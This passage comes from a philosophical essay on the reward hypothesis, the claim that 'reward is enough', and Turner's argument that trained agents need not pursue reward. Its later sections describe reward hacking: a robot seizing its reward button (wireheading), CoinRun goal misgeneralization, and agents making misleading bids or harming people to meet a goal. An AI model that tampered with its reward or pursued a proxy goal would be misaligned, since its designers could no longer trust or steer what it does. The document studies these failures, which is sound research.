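The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, h. This is the return defined earlier, except that the discount may differ between steps. Alice's wish about the fire fails for a different reason. Bowling and colleagues assume that if two policies lead to the same histories, neither is better, so they don't count her wish as a goal.

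### Skalse and Abate's counterexamples

A theorem of this kind does not show whether ordinary goals satisfy the axioms. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate claimed to have disproved Sutton's hypothesis with natural examples. Their fuller 2024 paper presents the result more modestly, as a set of limits on Markov rewards that consist of a single number. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to identify the best one. This is reasonable because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, and the reward still has to steer them towards the better of the policies they do find.

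Their first group of examples combines several rewards. Suppose a care robot has ten hours to divide between two patients, Ann and Ben, and its designer wants to maximize the hours given to whichever patient gets less. Giving all the time to Ann or all of it to Ben scores 0, and dividing it equally scores 5. If a single reward gives v for each of Ann's hours and w for each of Ben's, the three policies earn 10v, 10w and 5v + 5w. The last figure is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and no values of v and w make equal division the only best policy.

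Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a goal that combines several rewards only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. They compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. Bentham's total is such a sum, with everyone's happiness weighted equally, but a special concern for whoever is worst off cannot be written as one.

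The second group concerns risk. A designer might prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second has a higher expected return of 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The safe policy then has the higher expected utility, since the square root of 5 is about 2.2 and half the square root of 11 is about 1.7. But a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward over several steps, and adding the square roots of the separate rewards doesn't give the square root of their total. If the agent earns 4 and then 5, the square root of the total is 3, but the separate square roots add up to more than 4.2. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard cautious utilities across all possible courses of events.

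In the third group, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, the goal depends on what the agent could do. For example, a robot might be told to always be able to return to its starting point. It doesn't have to go back, but it must not pass through a door that locks behind it. A designer who knows where all such doors are can put a penalty on each one. A different building would need different penalties, and no single ordinary reward works in every building. Skalse and Abate object that choosing these penalties requires detailed knowledge of the environment, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue goals in environments that nobody has mapped.

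### Replies that allow richer rewards

Sutton's hypothesis requires the reward to be a single number but does not require that number to depend only on the current step. Many of the counterexamples work only under that restriction. Without it, Alice can give the robot a reward of 1 whenever it keeps to the same side as in the previous corridor, and the care robot's designer can stop rewarding the robot for Ann's hours after the fifth. Each designer either lets the reward depend on the past or adds the relevant fact about the past to the state.

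Bowling and colleagues show that the fifth axiom is unnecessary without the restriction to Markov rewards. If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the whole history so far. Suppose a holiday's utility is 0 before it starts, 3 after the first day, 2 after a rainy second day and 8 after the third. The rewards are 3, −1 and 6, which add up to 8, the utility of the whole holiday.

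I think this is a good answer to the charge that Skalse and Abate disproved the hypothesis, but it has drawbacks. As Bowling and colleagues acknowledge, the reward may now depend on everything that has ever happened, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate it. The answer also brings the claim closer to the trivial one, because a reward becomes easier to fit to whatever someone wants.

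A hedonist can make the same kind of reply about the Allais choices. He can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million would feel terrible, whereas winning nothing in the second case would be only a mild disappointment. The two outcomes are then different, and the woman who plays safe once and gambles once doesn't violate any axiom. This is plausible, but if the hedonist may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit his theory, then once again no choice could refute it.

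Bowling and colleagues have another answer to the evidence that people's choices break the axioms. They distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a consistent goal but pursue it badly. Psychological hedonists can use this answer only up to a point, because they are trying to explain what people do.

Richer rewards don't help with goals that violate one of the first four axioms. Suppose a designer wants her robot to collect as many cans as possible while averaging no more than one collision a day. Under one plan, it collects 5 cans a day with one collision, and under another, 10 cans with two. She prefers the first plan because the second breaks her limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the robot follows the plan or stays in its cupboard. The first plan then averages 2.5 cans and half a collision a day, and the second averages 5 cans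 and one collision. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the second. This reversal violates independence, because the coin toss adds the same chance of staying in the cupboard to both plans.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this point to living things. It argues that an animal's drives work as minimum requirements, which no single reward maximised in expectation can represent. It also offers evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal different kinds of prediction error and do not all carry the same number. But the argument about minimum requirements works only if the requirements apply to averages. A mouse has to eat enough to survive this particular winter, and a reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for starving represents that goal without breaking any axiom.

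### Mill's higher pleasures and continuity

Mill thought that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, are better in kind than pleasures of the body. His test was the preference of people who know both. If they would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another that they are capable of enjoying, the first is higher in quality. Bentham had put all pleasures on one scale, which raises the question of whether Mill's ranking fits on it.

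A woman might prefer a year of reading poetry to a lifetime supply of sweets, and prefer the sweets to nothing. Continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between the sweets for certain and a gamble that gives her the poetry with probability p and nothing otherwise. If she prefers any chance of the poetry, however small, to the sweets, there is no such p, because at p = 0 the gamble gives her nothing and she prefers the sweets. Continuity then fails, and no single reward can represent her preferences.

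Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove something similar for an outcome so bad that no probability of it is acceptable. They build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, each outcome can be assigned a list of numbers instead of one. The agent compares two outcomes by the first number in each list, and by the second only if the first numbers are equal, much as a dictionary orders words. The poetry lover's first number would be her expected amount of poetry, and her second would be her expected amount of sweets.

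However, Mill's test compares pleasures that people are certain to get, and a single reward signal can satisfy it. Suppose sweets are worth 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. Even an endless supply is then worth only 10. If the poetry is worth 11 at once, it is worth more than any quantity of sweets. But a 10/11 chance of the poetry is worth 10, the same as the endless supply, which gives the break-even point that continuity requires. The same can happen without discounting if a person can eat only so many sweets in a lifetime. The ranking breaks continuity only if it also holds for tiny chances of the higher pleasure.

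Very few people seem to have preferences as strict as that. A woman who put poetry strictly first would never cross a road to buy sweets, since she might be run over and never read again. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only goals that must not be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. Mill said that the superior quality of a higher pleasure makes quantity "of small account", which is weaker than saying that quantity counts for nothing. On that reading, he could keep Bentham's single scale and place poetry very high on it, but it would then be harder to say what he meant by a difference in kind.

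### Criticism since 2024

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan include the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think have shaped the field too much. They want researchers to abandon the other two, the habits of modelling environments more carefully than agents and of treating learning as a search for a final solution. But they say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, because Sutton offered it as a hypothesis. They advise researchers to keep using rewards while remembering that anyone who writes a reward function has accepted all five axioms.

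They worry mainly about completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may not be comparable, or that there may be no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a student were indifferent between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician, an extra £100 a year for nurses would lead her to choose nursing. If the extra money leaves her just as undecided, she probably has no ranking of the two careers.

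Being unable to put two goods on a common scale is different from being unable to rank them. The strict poetry lover can rank any two options, so she satisfies completeness, but she violates continuity because no amount of sweets is worth any amount of poetry to her. Putting all options on one scale requires both conditions. A designer who can't compare two outcomes may still have to choose between them, and any reward will imply some ranking. The agent can act on that reward, but it misrepresents what the designer thinks.

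Other critics object to rewards on practical grounds. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the hypothesis a barrier to progress on long tasks, such as complex video games where reward is rare, and recommends planning directly from goals and constraints. This objection could be right even if the representation claim is true, since a reward may represent a goal but be of little use for finding out how to achieve it.

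*The syntax and semantics of goals*, which Abel and Ho published in September 2026, treats rewards as one language for goals among many. Some of the other languages, including ranked lists of rewards, logical rules about the order of events, and small programs that calculate a reward, can express more than Markov rewards can. But computers can plan efficiently with Markov rewards, because the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Abel and Ho suggest that the field may have chosen its way of adding up rewards largely to keep this calculation simple. If so, the popularity of rewards is weak evidence that goals naturally take that form.

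### What a true representation claim would imply about motives

Even if the representation claim is true and every goal anyone has satisfies the axioms, it does not follow that anyone wants reward. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts with preferences and uses reward to represent them. A mother who wants only her child's recovery, and would happily forget that she had helped, has preferences that satisfy the axioms. Her reward could be 1 if the child recovers and 0 otherwise. She maximises this reward in the mathematical sense, but she wants her child to be well, not a feeling of her own.

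The reward is also not unique. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, because doubling every reward leaves all preferences unchanged. Rewards that differ by more than scale can also produce the same best plan. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and also to improve on the previous day's time. If she gains a point for every minute she improves and loses nothing for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate between slow and fast days forever. If she also loses a point for every minute she slips back, the gains and losses cancel over each cycle, and the points no longer distort her training. She can then have the same best plan as a runner without these extra points, so the plan alone does not show whether a runner cares about yesterday's time.

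If the preferences belong to the designer, Alice, a perfect reward would express exactly what she wants. None of these theorems describes how training affects the agent, Bob, so they don't establish what he will come to want.

The representation claim could still count against one form of hedonism if it is false of people. Bentham's strict hedonist chooses whatever has the highest expected balance of pleasure over pain, so her preferences must satisfy the first four axioms. If the student cannot rank her two careers, even after thinking carefully about how much she would enjoy each, she is not choosing by a single total of expected pleasure. If she can rank them and all her other preferences satisfy the axioms, she might be a hedonist, but this would not prove it, because the mother's preferences might satisfy the axioms too.

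## The claim that reward is enough, 2021 to 2026

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all of the AI company DeepMind, made the sufficiency claim in *Reward is enough*. They warned in a footnote not to confuse it with the reward hypothesis. They argued that even a simple reward can produce intelligence if the agent has to obtain it in a complicated world.

### How one reward could require many abilities

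The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complicated environment, an agent can't earn much reward without abilities such as perception, memory and planning.
2. So any behaviour that earns the most reward there will show those abilities.
3. This is true of many different rewards, because the difficulty comes mainly from the environment.
4. A powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error to maximise its reward will therefore acquire the abilities.

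Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. It has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them. Nuts vary in size and quality, lie under leaves or soil, and run out in winter, so it also has to handle them skilfully and plan where to store them. Other squirrels steal, so it helps to bluff about where the nuts are. Silver and colleagues think the single reward explains why the squirrel has these abilities, whereas a separate goal for each one would only describe what the ability does. The single reward would also explain why the abilities work together, since they all serve the same end.

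"Reward is enough" supports the third step with the example of an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. At first the agent needs only to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company. Someone who wanted an intelligent agent might therefore not need to choose its reward very carefully.

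Silver and colleagues argue for the first three steps but call the fourth a conjecture. They do not guarantee that an agent will learn quickly, and they accept that someone could construct an environment in which the agent learns nothing. The lack of a guarantee matters because the second step is almost true by definition. For example, if nobody can get rich in a town without speaking Dutch, the richest people there speak Dutch, but a newcomer who wants money may still never learn the language.

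"Reward is enough" distinguishes its claim from the trivial one that a designer can find a reward for any behaviour. A robot would learn to identify nuts if it got a point for each correct answer, but the paper claims that it would also learn this if it needed nuts to earn a different reward.

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together and discovered new openings. The same method also worked for chess, which requires different skills. They acknowledge that these games are far narrower than the environments animals live in.

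### Social intelligence

Economists and computer scientists often describe social intelligence as finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of the environment, so an agent learns how people respond to it the same way it learns how doors and weather behave.

Adapting to an opponent can earn more than playing the equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which earns 0 on average if a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. If an opponent plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, an agent that always plays paper wins half its games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so it earns 0.25 per game on average. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses every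 game until it changes too. An agent facing opponents who learn therefore has to be hard to predict, and may also have to hide what it knows.

The account explains why an agent would understand other people, but not why it would care about them. A fraudster, for example, needs to know what his victims believe and want, and may know it better than their friends do.

### The comparison with Bentham

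Bentham, like Silver and colleagues, explains many kinds of behavior by a single quantity. He explains a theft, a gift and an evening at a concert by the pleasure each person expects, while they use a squirrel's hunger to explain why it buries nuts and bluffs.

But Bentham wanted to know which of the available actions a person will choose, so that a lawmaker could influence the choice. He could assume that a thief knows how to pick a lock, whereas Silver and colleagues want to explain how an agent acquires such skills.

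Reward also differs from pleasure, because an agent need not feel its reward. The reward can depend on pebbles or games of Go as easily as on food.

The sufficiency claim, even if true, is poor evidence for hedonism. Silver and colleagues say that a squirrel would develop much the same abilities whether its reward was for eating, surviving, avoiding pain or having offspring. If so, we can infer little from its abilities about which of these it is pursuing. Sidgwick argued against psychological hedonists that survival was at least as plausible an unconscious aim as pleasure. His objection doesn't affect Silver and colleagues' claim, which doesn't depend on which aim is the real one.

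### Whether the argument is circular

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the sufficiency claim so vague that it is almost meaningless. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward. Roitblat concludes that they are using reward maximisation to explain the ability to maximise reward. He compares them to the student in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

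This is a fair criticism of what "Reward Is Enough" says about intelligence in general, but not of what it says about separate abilities such as memory. Someone can test whether an agent has memory without knowing anything about its reward. The claim that an agent would need memory to keep a kitchen clean could turn out to be false, for example if the agent could manage by checking every cupboard each time.

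Roitblat also warns against assuming that every feature exists because it solved a problem. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared features that arise as by-products to the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces resulted from the architect's choice of arches, and artists then decorated them. Some human abilities may also be by-products. If people enjoy music only because their hearing evolved for speech, musical ability did not arise to serve any reward of its own.

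Roitblat's most important objection is that reward selects among actions but does not create them. A mouse put in a dark cave won't learn to fly or navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. He argues that AlphaZero's designers had already solved much of the problem by giving it the rules, a way of representing the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It could not have decided to treat Go as a different kind of problem, and he doubts it could have learned Monopoly.

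Silver and colleagues could reply that a few simple actions can combine into plans no designer has thought of. If a robot can take any of ten actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps. AlphaZero found new openings on its own by combining moves from a fixed list. But 10²⁰ sequences are far too many to try at random, so the agent needs a way to find the promising ones. Roitblat is right that a reward does not provide one, and that an agent with general intelligence would have to find its own ways of representing new problems.

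### Several objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents may become intelligent by maximising reward, but object to representing reward as a single number. They point out that such rewards have formal limits and make it harder to adapt when priorities change.

Suppose a delivery robot scores two routes for speed and for saving battery power. Route A gets 8 for speed and 2 for saving power, while route B gets 3 and 6. If the two scores count equally, A wins 10 to 9. If the robot's owner then decides that only saving power matters, a robot that kept the scores separate can switch to B at once, but one that learned only the totals has to start learning again.

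Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have no single reward. An injured animal must react to pain immediately but can ignore hunger for hours. In many kinds of learning, dopamine seems to carry a prediction error rather than a reward. A region at the front of the brain may compare different goods on a common scale, but food counts for more on that scale when the animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty.

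The last point is weaker than it looks, because a designer can give a robot a reward of 5 for a meal when its stomach is empty and 1 when it is full, and the reward is still one number at each step. Evidence against a single reward would have to show that an animal has two drives and no consistent way of settling conflicts between them.

Vamplew and colleagues consider another reply, based on evolution. Natural selection favours only reproductive success, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, company and sex, so an agent with a single reward might likewise develop several inner rewards. They answer that the agent would have to change its own internal structure, and that having designers build in several objectives from the start would be more practical. That may be good engineering advice, but it largely gives up the claim that a single reward could never be enough.

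They also worry about safety, and compare the pebble collector to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that uses up everything on Earth to make paperclips. In a local electricity market, software that minimises one household's costs might learn to submit misleading bids. These are reasons not to build such agents, but they don't show that the agents would lack intelligence. If anything, the paperclip machine is frightening only if maximising one reward can make it very capable.

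### Economic man and behaviourism

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the claim that reward is enough to the older ideas of economic man and behaviourism. Economic man is the simplified person in economics who always pursues wealth efficiently. Behaviourism is the school of psychology that explains behaviour by past stimuli, responses and reinforcement.

Glukhov argues against economic man by pointing out that most innovators can expect little or no financial return, and that a typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than he could have earned honestly. These examples show that people don't simply maximise income, but they don't refute Silver and colleagues, whose reward need not be money. Glukhov expects this reply. Anyone who adds "calling" and "personal fulfilment" to explain why innovators carry on has to say how to identify these rewards independently. Otherwise they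 can explain every career, like the hedonist who finds a hidden pleasure behind every sacrifice.

Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because its agents can build and use internal states, such as memories and predictions. Glukhov replies that even B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, denied only that psychologists needed internal states to explain behaviour, not that such states exist. But that distinction is important, because a program that predicts the result of each move and compares the predictions uses its internal states to choose, so nobody can explain its choice without them.

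A better reason for concern is that behaviourism failed to explain language. Roitblat recalls the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner. If a person looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner had to assume that they had been rewarded for saying this about similar paintings. The person might equally have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could have imagined a past reward for any of these. Silver and colleagues claim that people can speak because speaking is useful, for example in warning others or bargaining for food. They can avoid Skinner's mistake because they don't claim that every remark has earned a reward before. But usefulness alone does not explain how a child learns grammar.

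Glukhov also doubts that a reward can specify what an agent should not do. Silver and colleagues say that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would learn to encourage children to make less mess. He replies that it could also get rid of the children. Its designer can add penalties, but somebody intelligent then has to foresee what the robot might do, and reconsider when the household changes, such as when the family buys a parakeet. The example shows, without implying that the robot would be stupid, that earning a reward and doing what the designer wanted can require very different behaviour.

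### Haas on evaluation and the mind

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) asks what the success of reinforcement learning implies about minds in general. Philosophers have usually thought of the mind as something that represents facts and reasons about them. Haas argues that it also constantly rates things as better or worse, and that these ratings help determine what a person notices, remembers and does. Most of this happens automatically, without the person's awareness.

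Her most surprising evidence comes from vision. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the two images alternately rather than mixed together. When one image has been associated with a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer. So reward seems to influence what people see as well as what they decide to do.

Haas makes a weaker claim than Silver and colleagues. She rejects the idea that evaluation guides every selection the mind makes, because a single counterexample would refute it and evolution probably produced some abilities that work differently. She also thinks it would be hard to test whether evaluation is more basic than thought, because someone could describe any behaviour as maximising reward.

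Haas finds three claims in *Reward is enough*: that reward is the best way to understand intelligence, that intelligent processes simply are ways of maximising reward, and that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. Engineers can use only the last to decide what to build. Haas therefore treats it as a practical bet that reinforcement learning will reach general intelligence without handcrafted knowledge or pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large collection of examples. Repeated failures would count against the bet, so researchers can test it at least indirectly.

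Applying this to people raises the question of where their rewards come from. A video game awards points, but the taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the brain has to give it a value. Pleasure might provide that value, as a hedonist would expect. Or people might set themselves goals, such as getting married, and generate rewards based on how close they are to reaching them. Haas leaves the question open.

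Neither answer would make people egoists. Haas's guide for philosophers of mind describes the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory that to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward. One of his examples is wanting his father to be happy. On this theory, his brain's reward system treats his father's happiness as a reward, but the desire is still about his father. Haas's own theory adds expected value to cover instrumental desires, such as wanting to grind coffee beans to make coffee.

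Haas and Sutton discussed these questions in 2023 at the annual conference of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, where Sutton made his remark about hedonism with foresight. According to Taha, the discussion distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, which are biological signals of reward and value but can diverge from them. An athlete, for example, puts up with painful training to reach a goal, though a hedonist can say that the athlete expects to enjoy winning enough to make up for the pain. The Parkinson's patients who compulsively take L-DOPA without much enjoying it are a clearer case of this divergence.

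Taha also reports their point that people can't choose what motivates them. For example, someone who loves pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. Haas and Sutton disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain, and about whether to recognise AI agents as individuals.

### The era of experience

When *Reward is enough* appeared, language models were already learning by predicting the next word in huge collections of human writing. Silver and colleagues doubted that this could be enough. They argued that a model that imitates people will mostly learn what people already know. For example, many recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

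Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give language models more credit. They say that training on human data has produced a "sweeping level of generality", so that one model can write poetry and solve physics problems. But TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports their view that progress from human data alone is slowing. They expect the next generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". This is a more cautious claim than the bet Haas described, because it leaves some room for human data.

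In a set of lecture slides, Sutton describes a long and reluctant move in AI towards experience, in four steps. Researchers first built agents that have experience, then expressed the agents' goals as reward. The remaining steps are to define an agent's state by its own experience and to treat knowledge as the ability to predict experience. Sutton quotes the 2021 hypothesis under the step about reward.

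Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* reported that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap. The funding is evidence that investors have confidence in Silver, but not that the method works.

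### Whether pretraining counts against the thesis

Go shows that human examples can be useful without being necessary. Haas's guide describes how the system that first reached superhuman play in 2016 learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero later learned without human games. Silver's superlearner would likewise acquire knowledge in general without human examples.

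However, Go is an unusually favourable case. A computer can easily play millions of games, and the rules determine who has won. A program that moves at random wins about half its games against another that does the same, so it gets useful rewards from the start. Suppose a program has to answer a mathematics question in 100 words, choosing each word at random from 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible answers, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. But a pretrained model that answers the question correctly once in twenty attempts can start improving straight away.

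In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained language model called R1-Zero. It mainly rewarded correct final answers and showed the model no human examples of step-by-step reasoning at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. But the model had already learned language and much mathematics from human text, and researchers disagree about how much such training adds new abilities rather than making a model use existing ones more reliably.

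Pretraining weakens the claim that abilities generally arise in the service of reward, because language models learned to write grammatically by having their predictions corrected, before they received any rewards. Calling each correct prediction a reward would ignore Barto's distinction between rewards and corrections, and would make the claim that reward is enough much less interesting. Pretraining doesn't refute that claim, since there may be more than one way to produce intelligence.

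A better reply for Silver and colleagues is that no animal starts from nothing either. They accept that a newborn gazelle may have to know how to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They also count teachers and libraries as part of a person's environment. Human text could likewise be part of an agent's environment, and a designer could give the agent some knowledge in advance, as evolution did for the gazelle.

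It is hard to decide how much an agent can learn by other means and still count as support for the claim. An agent that learns to read because reading helps it earn reward is a good example, but one that absorbs most of human knowledge before its first reward is not, because reward explains only what it learned afterwards. So far, the AI systems with the widest range of abilities have started with that knowledge, which counts against Haas's version of the bet. A superlearner that came to understand language and science without human text would be strong evidence for it, although its designers would still have had to build a world in which that understanding earned reward.

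## The argument that reward is not what trained agents pursue

Even if Silver and colleagues are right that an agent can become highly capable by learning to earn reward, the agent may not want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that agents trained by reward will mostly come to want other things. Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, says he used to believe that trained agents would want reward.

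Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't have both. Suppose a cleaning robot can either press a button that gives it reward but leaves the floor dirty, or clean the floor and get no reward. A reward optimizer presses the button, while a robot that wants clean floors cleans the floor, even if it acquired this goal through reward. During training, robots normally get reward only by cleaning the floor, so both kinds behave the same way and earn the same reward.

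### How a reward changes an agent

Policy-gradient methods train an agent by making rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest case, a program can go left or right and keeps a score for each. Its probability of going left is

P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score for left − score for right))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. After the program acts, the score for the action it took rises by

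step size × reward × (1 − probability of that action)

and the other score falls by the same amount. Suppose the step size is 1, and the program goes left and earns a reward of 1. The score for left rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the score for right falls to −0.5. The difference between them is now 1, so the probability of going left rises to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the program goes left again and earns another 1, the probability rises to about 0.82.

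Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier that sets the size of the change. Afterwards the program contains two scores, and neither represents reward as a goal. The program is now more likely to go left, but if the reward moved to the right, nothing in the program would make it go right instead.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of two scores, but the principle is the same. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but he corrected this a few months later because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. For example, a network might have a 90% chance of going right but happen to go left and earn a reward. The update then makes going left more likely, even though most of the network's computations favoured going right. Turner's corrected version is that reward makes certain actions more likely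 in certain situations, and shapes the agent's thinking in the process.

Turner concludes that designers should not treat reward as a statement of how good each outcome is. A designer might reward a robot for approaching a piece of trash because this helps it learn, even though she sees no value in a robot that stands next to trash. Turner's conclusion is consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which does not describe how training affects an agent.

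### Pizza and trash

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with her friends. She thinks that seeing them will be fun and that the pizza shop is nearby. When the slice is in front of her, she thinks of lifting it to her mouth. The taste releases reward in her brain, which makes her more likely to think and act this way again, even though her thoughts were not about reward.

She might instead have thought about how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner accepts that the reward would then strengthen her tendency to act for the sake of reward, and that she could gradually become a reward optimizer. But she would also have been thinking about ordinary things, such as where the door was, and the reward would strengthen those thoughts too.

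In Turner's other example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later works out that the button causes the reward and considers pressing it. Turner doubts it would, because its training has strengthened ways of recognising trash and putting it away, but never a plan to obtain reward. If it cares about tidiness, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the trash would stay on the floor.

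Seizing control of one's own reward is called wireheading. The name comes from experiments such as those of James Olds and Peter Milner, who reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into their own brains. Turner thinks most people would refuse to wirehead for the same reason the robot would. They have come to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and know they would neglect those things if they wireheaded. But the robot's refusal depends on its having a settled goal before it first presses the button. If it bumped into the button early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

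Turner also makes a concession in a footnote. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If pleasure counts as reward, this makes most people reward optimizers where pizza is concerned. Turner does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals, and believes only that reward won't be the main motive of an intelligent agent. A hedonist could reasonably ask why people would choose pleasure over pizza but not over the other things they want.

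### Whether training selects for wanting reward

Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but we can't infer from this alone that they want reward. Turner argues that the same inference fails for evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception.

His more direct reply is that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the building. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal, and one that wants to touch red things would all earn the same reward. The rewards alone give no reason to expect the first agent rather than either of the others.

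Evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce agents that want it but, as Turner acknowledges, it doesn't show that trained agents won't want reward. The comparison is also weaker if training is much better than evolution at finding the agents that earn the most reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI researcher, points out that evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A man who wanted only to pass on his genes would donate at every opportunity. A training program with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks before any existed and train its agents for them.

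### The limits of convergence theorems

Convergence theorems are another reason to expect agents to optimize reward. For some learning methods, these theorems guarantee that the agent will eventually find the policy with the highest expected return. If that policy includes pressing a reward button, the agent will eventually press it.

One such method is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state using the values of the states next to it. Turner imagines a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug is worth 100, γ is 0.9, and a man lives twenty steps away from it. The first round of updates gives a value of 100 to the place one step from the drug, the second gives 90 to the place two steps away, and the twentieth gives 100 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5, to the man's home. If nothing at home offers a return of more than 10, value iteration makes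 him set off for the drug, whatever he cared about before.

This works only because value iteration is given a model of what every action leads to. Methods that learn from experience generally need to try every action in every state, often many times, before such a guarantee applies. A robot can't safely do this in the real world, because some actions, such as driving off a roof, could destroy it. If the program from earlier goes left a hundred times in a row and earns 1 each time, its probability of going right falls to about 1 in 200. Going right might earn 10, but the program could take a long time to try it.

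Turner is right that the theorems don't apply to robots in the real world. But an agent may not have to try the button. A person can learn what heroin does by reading about it, and an agent that can reason about untried actions might discover wireheading the same way.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to show trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

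Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The designers had correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but running right earned the same reward throughout training and was probably easier to learn.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score needs to be compared with that of an agent that ignores the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin around. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that ignored the coin would have got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

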